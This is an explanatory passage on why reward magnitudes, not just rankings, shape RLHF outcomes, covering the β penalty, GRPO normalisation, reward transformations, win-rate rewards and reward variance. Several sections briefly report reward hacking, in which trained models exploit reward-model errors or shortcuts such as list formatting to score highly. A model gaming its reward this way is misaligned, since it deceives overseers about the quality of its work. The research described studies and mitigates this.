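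Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and β is 1. If the better answer's reward is higher by 1, the trained model gives that answer 73.1% of the time. If its reward is higher by 3, the model gives it 95.3% of the time, although the ranking is the same.

With three answers, the middle one's score matters too. The table assumes a reference model that gives the brilliant answer 20% of the time, the decent one 60% and the harmful one 20%. The brilliant answer scores 1, the harmful one scores 0, and β is 0.2.

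| Score of the decent answer | Brilliant | Decent | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 59.7% | 39.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 91.1% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

As β approaches zero, the probability of the brilliant answer approaches 100% in both rows. Without a penalty, the distances would matter only if something else stopped the model from always giving the brilliant answer.

### Harmless and harmful changes

Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change the optimal model's answer probabilities, because it multiplies every e^(r/β) and Z by the same number, which cancels. This is convenient because comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine the constant. The constant does affect the highest average reward a model could reach, so *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures the improvement over a fixed comparison model, which removes the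 constant.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number has the same effect as dividing β by it. Developers who try several values of β and keep the best one therefore correct any error in the overall scale without knowing its size.

Multiplying the rewards by a different number for each prompt is like using a different β for each prompt, so a single β cannot correct it. A single β also cannot correct a nonlinear stretch, which changes the ratios of the gaps between rewards. Suppose the decent answer should score 0.7 but the reward model scores it at 0.3. Raising β to about 0.43 returns the brilliant answer's probability to 59.7%, but the harmful answer then has a probability of 5.7% instead of 0.4%.

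Small reward errors can have large effects if β is small. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.23 in the difference between two answers' rewards changes the odds between them by a factor of ten. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in raters' judgments could affect these odds through the reward model, but notes that the size of the effect in real systems is still unknown.

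### One model for many prompts

The solution above treats each prompt separately, but changing a language model's answer to one prompt can also change its answers to others. As an extreme case, suppose a single setting, p, controls how a model answers both the medicine prompt and the birthday poem prompt. The model gives the correct dose with probability p on the first and the lovely poem with probability 1 − p on the second. The reference model has p = 0.5, and the two prompts are equally common.

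If the correct dose earns d more reward than the wrong one, and the lovely poem earns k more than the dull one, the average reward is (dp + k(1 − p))/2 plus a constant. This is the two-answer problem again, with a gap of (d − k)/2, so the best p is σ((d − k)/(2β)), where σ is the logistic function. The table compares this model with one that can adjust each answer freely, for β = 1.

| Lead of the correct dose | Lead of the lovely poem | Free model: dose, poem | Shared setting: dose, poem |
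|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 95.3%, 73.1% | 73.1%, 26.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 95.3%, 99.3% | 26.9%, 73.1% |

Multiplying the poem's rewards by five only makes the free model better at poems, but it makes the other model worse at doses than it was before training. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem implies that we cannot tell which row is right from the order of the responses within each prompt. Real language models have far more than one setting, so their conflicts between prompts are presumably milder.

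Some training methods deliberately rescale the rewards for each prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, study group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates a group of answers to each prompt and converts each reward R into

(R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own scale. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this weights questions differently in the objective, depending on their difficulty.

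The effect is easiest to calculate when an automatic checker marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Training without the division maximises the average success rate p, while training with the division and large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. With the division, a small improvement in p counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a collection of 215,608 maths problems, the division raises the share of the training signal from problems with extreme success rates from 13.9% to 24.7%. This may be useful, because in their simulation GRPO improved success rates on the hardest problems, while training without the division stalled on them.

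With learned rewards, the division discards information about how much a difference in reward on one prompt matters compared with a difference on another. If two answers about a dose score 0 and 10, and two poems score 0 and 1, both pairs have the same values after the division, even if the reward model had correctly learned that the dose matters ten times as much.

The same problem arises when each answer has several rewards. If GRPO adds them up before normalising, a pair of answers with totals of 0 and 1 produces the same signal as a pair with totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, so an answer that is better on two criteria gets twice the signal of one that is better on only one. *Two is better than one* (2026) also normalises separately, because one of its two rewards otherwise outweighed the other in the training signal by roughly a factor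 of ten. But giving every reward the same spread also sets an exchange rate between them, which may not match how much people care about each criterion.

### Transforming rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change reward magnitudes on purpose. They want the trained model to give the answers that the reference model would give if we kept only the good ones. An answer is good if a person would prefer it to a chosen benchmark answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an answer y is good is σ(r(y) − r(benchmark)).

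By Bayes' rule, keeping only the good answers multiplies each reference probability by that answer's chance of being good. Penalised training with β = 1 multiplies it by e^reward, so the right reward for this goal is

log σ(r(y) − r(benchmark))

The transformed score rises almost linearly for answers well below the benchmark and levels off above it. Suppose one answer beats the benchmark 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the better answer by 10, although people would hardly notice the difference. Training on the transformed scores multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

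The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one answer beats the benchmark 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% and 99% of the time. The raw rewards, which are log-odds, add up to 4.39 for both answers, so training on their sum favours neither. If the two judgments are independent, the chance of being good on both criteria is 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second, and the transformed sum favours the first by a factor of 1.8. Because summing transformed rewards can rank answers differently from summing raw ones, the transformation can change the result of best-of-n selection, even though a monotone transformation of a single reward cannot.

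Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful, harmless or both. Training on transformed rewards gave better results than training on raw ones at every level of drift from the reference model, according to two automated judges. The models trained on raw rewards also relied more on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

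Testing the two parts of the transformation separately supported the theory. Subtracting the benchmark's score made no difference by itself, as expected, because it shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same constant. Applying log σ without this subtraction made the results worse. The constant in each prompt's scores is arbitrary, so the curve then levels off at an arbitrary point.

A later comparison was less favourable. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. The paper's own method uses σ(r(y) − r(reference answer)), the estimated probability that an answer beats one from the reference model. The table shows how often another language model judged the trained models better than the original one, adjusted for length.

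| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus its running mean, divided by its standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Wang and colleagues' log σ | 47.6% |
| Fu and colleagues' σ | 70.8% |

Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 did nearly as well as the best method, though at any given moment it is only a positive affine transformation. It probably helped by shrinking the rewards relative to a very weak penalty. In a separate test, strengthening the penalty tenfold also improved the win rate, so much of the damage in this experiment seems to have come from the overall scale of the rewards, which adjusting β can correct.

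Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly keeps performance high for longer, so developers are less likely to stop training at the wrong time. It helped less with GRPO, and one of the four base models they tested did not collapse even with raw rewards.

### Replacing rewards with win rates

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) discards the distances between the reward model's scores. It replaces each answer's score with the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that the answer beats, counting ties as half. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves this share unchanged. If there are no ties, the shares for the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so every prompt has the same scale.

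The distances now come from how often the reference model gives each answer. If it gives brilliant, decent and harmful answers 20%, 60% and 20% of the time, they score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The decent answer is halfway between the other two, whether people value it at 0.7 or 0.3. If the reference model gave them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, they would score 0.95, 0.75 and 0.3, and the decent answer would be 69% of the way from the harmful answer to the brilliant one.

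Balashankar and colleagues then transform each answer's win rate, u, to suit how developers will use the model. Training on u maximises the chance that a single answer beats one from the reference model, for a given penalty. If the user will get the best of four answers, e^(10u) works better, because it gives most weight to the top of the range. To defend against an attacker who tries a prompt repeatedly until the model gives a harmful answer, they use −e^(−10u), which gives most weight to avoiding the worst answers. The most useful magnitudes therefore depend on how the model will be used as well as on people's values.

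They estimated each win rate from 100 answers per prompt. Compared with the best existing methods, win rates improved by up to 3% for best-of-four answers on helpfulness, 8% for best-of-four summaries, and 5% for the worst of several answers on harmlessness. But a win rate counts a narrow win as much as a large one, so we can't tell from these results whether discarding the distances did any harm.

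They also found that an ordinary reward model's scores were unevenly spread, by different amounts for different prompts, and called this miscalibration. But an uneven spread can be correct. If nearly all the answers to a prompt are equally good, their scores should be close together, and spreading them evenly exaggerates the differences.

### Reward variance

Magnitudes also affect how fast a model learns. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, gives the better one with probability p, and gets g more reward for it. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of the better answer is p(1 − p)g. If g is 0.01 instead of 1, this gradient is a hundredth as large, even though the ranking of the two answers is the same.

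Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the rewards for the answers a language model is likely to give. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by ten.

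A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still have low variance if it scores all the likely answers nearly equally and has large gaps only for unlikely ones. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow, and that training can be fast with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly if it scores one good answer much higher than the rest.

In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the "true" reward. They compared this reward with five reward models trained on comparisons and with a version of the true reward that kept the order of the rewards but compressed the gaps between them. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale.

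| Reward | Variance | Pairs of the language model's answers ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned only from other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed distances | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. Across the rewards tested, improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy in the table's last column. These figures come from only a few rewards, one of which was built to be accurate and slow.

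For the first couple of training passes, a learned reward worked better than the true one. This is evidence that magnitudes matter, but not that they should match people's values, since exaggerated differences can speed up learning. With longer training, the benefits of learned rewards level off sooner and can reverse because of reward hacking. High variance is also not enough. Among four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised its own scores most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much.

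The right reward variance also depends on the language model, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one model's likely answers but similar scores to another's. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, which would undo a compression that shrinks all the differences between those rewards by the same factor, but not one that leaves most of the rewards close together and a few far away.

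### Why log-odds may suit this objective

Bradley–Terry scores have a natural role in penalised training even if they don't measure utility. The difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so with β = 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds by the odds from people's choices. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and people prefer the first 73.1% of the time, the trained model gives the first 73.1% of the time. With β = 0.5, training squares the odds from people's choices, which raises the figure to 88.1%. Developers can treat this as a rule for how far comparisons should move the model.

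The rule can work even if the scores come only from how developers made the pairs. If winners come from a strong model and losers from a weak one, an answer's score is the log density ratio, log(p₊/p₋). If the weak model is also the reference and β is 1, training multiplies p₋ by p₊/p₋, which gives p₊, so the trained model copies the strong one. In the earlier example, the weak model's probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% become 30%, 60% and 10%. The distances between scores are exactly right for imitating the strong model, even though they don't measure anyone's strength of preference.

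An error in the reward magnitudes can even be useful. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that when one answer always beats another, reward models in practice underestimate the reward gap that the comparisons imply, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model can still keep the trained model close to it.

However, people can be as unanimous in rejecting a spelling mistake as in rejecting a fatal dose. This does little harm if training can correct both errors. But if correcting one makes the other worse, as with the single shared setting, training may correct the less serious one.

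There is little direct evidence on how often such errors matter. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) tried eight calibrations of the reward and found that results differed about as little as they did between repeated runs, which varied by 1 to 2.5 points. But it tested only one kind of task, and the result may not apply to models that must trade off the quality of poems against the quality of medical advice. *DDO-RM* (2026) warns that its method, which uses the reward values of a whole set of answers, is more sensitive to calibration than methods that use only pairwise order, and leaves a full test to later work.

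### Right-or-wrong rewards

Some current training doesn't require deciding how much a middling answer is worth. Bay and Yearick describe GRPO as the main method for training models to reason on problems with checkable answers. When the only rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, there is no intermediate outcome to value, just as in a game that can end only in a win or a loss. The weight of each problem still matters, and so does the variance of rewards within a group of answers. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight answers to the maths problems are entirely right or entirely wrong. The rewards in those groups have zero variance, so the model learns nothing from them.

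An automatic checker can grade a sum, but it cannot decide which of two birthday poems is better. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still calls pairwise comparisons central to aligning language models with human preferences. Developers who train one model on both kinds of task therefore also need to decide how much reward a correct sum should earn relative to a better poem.
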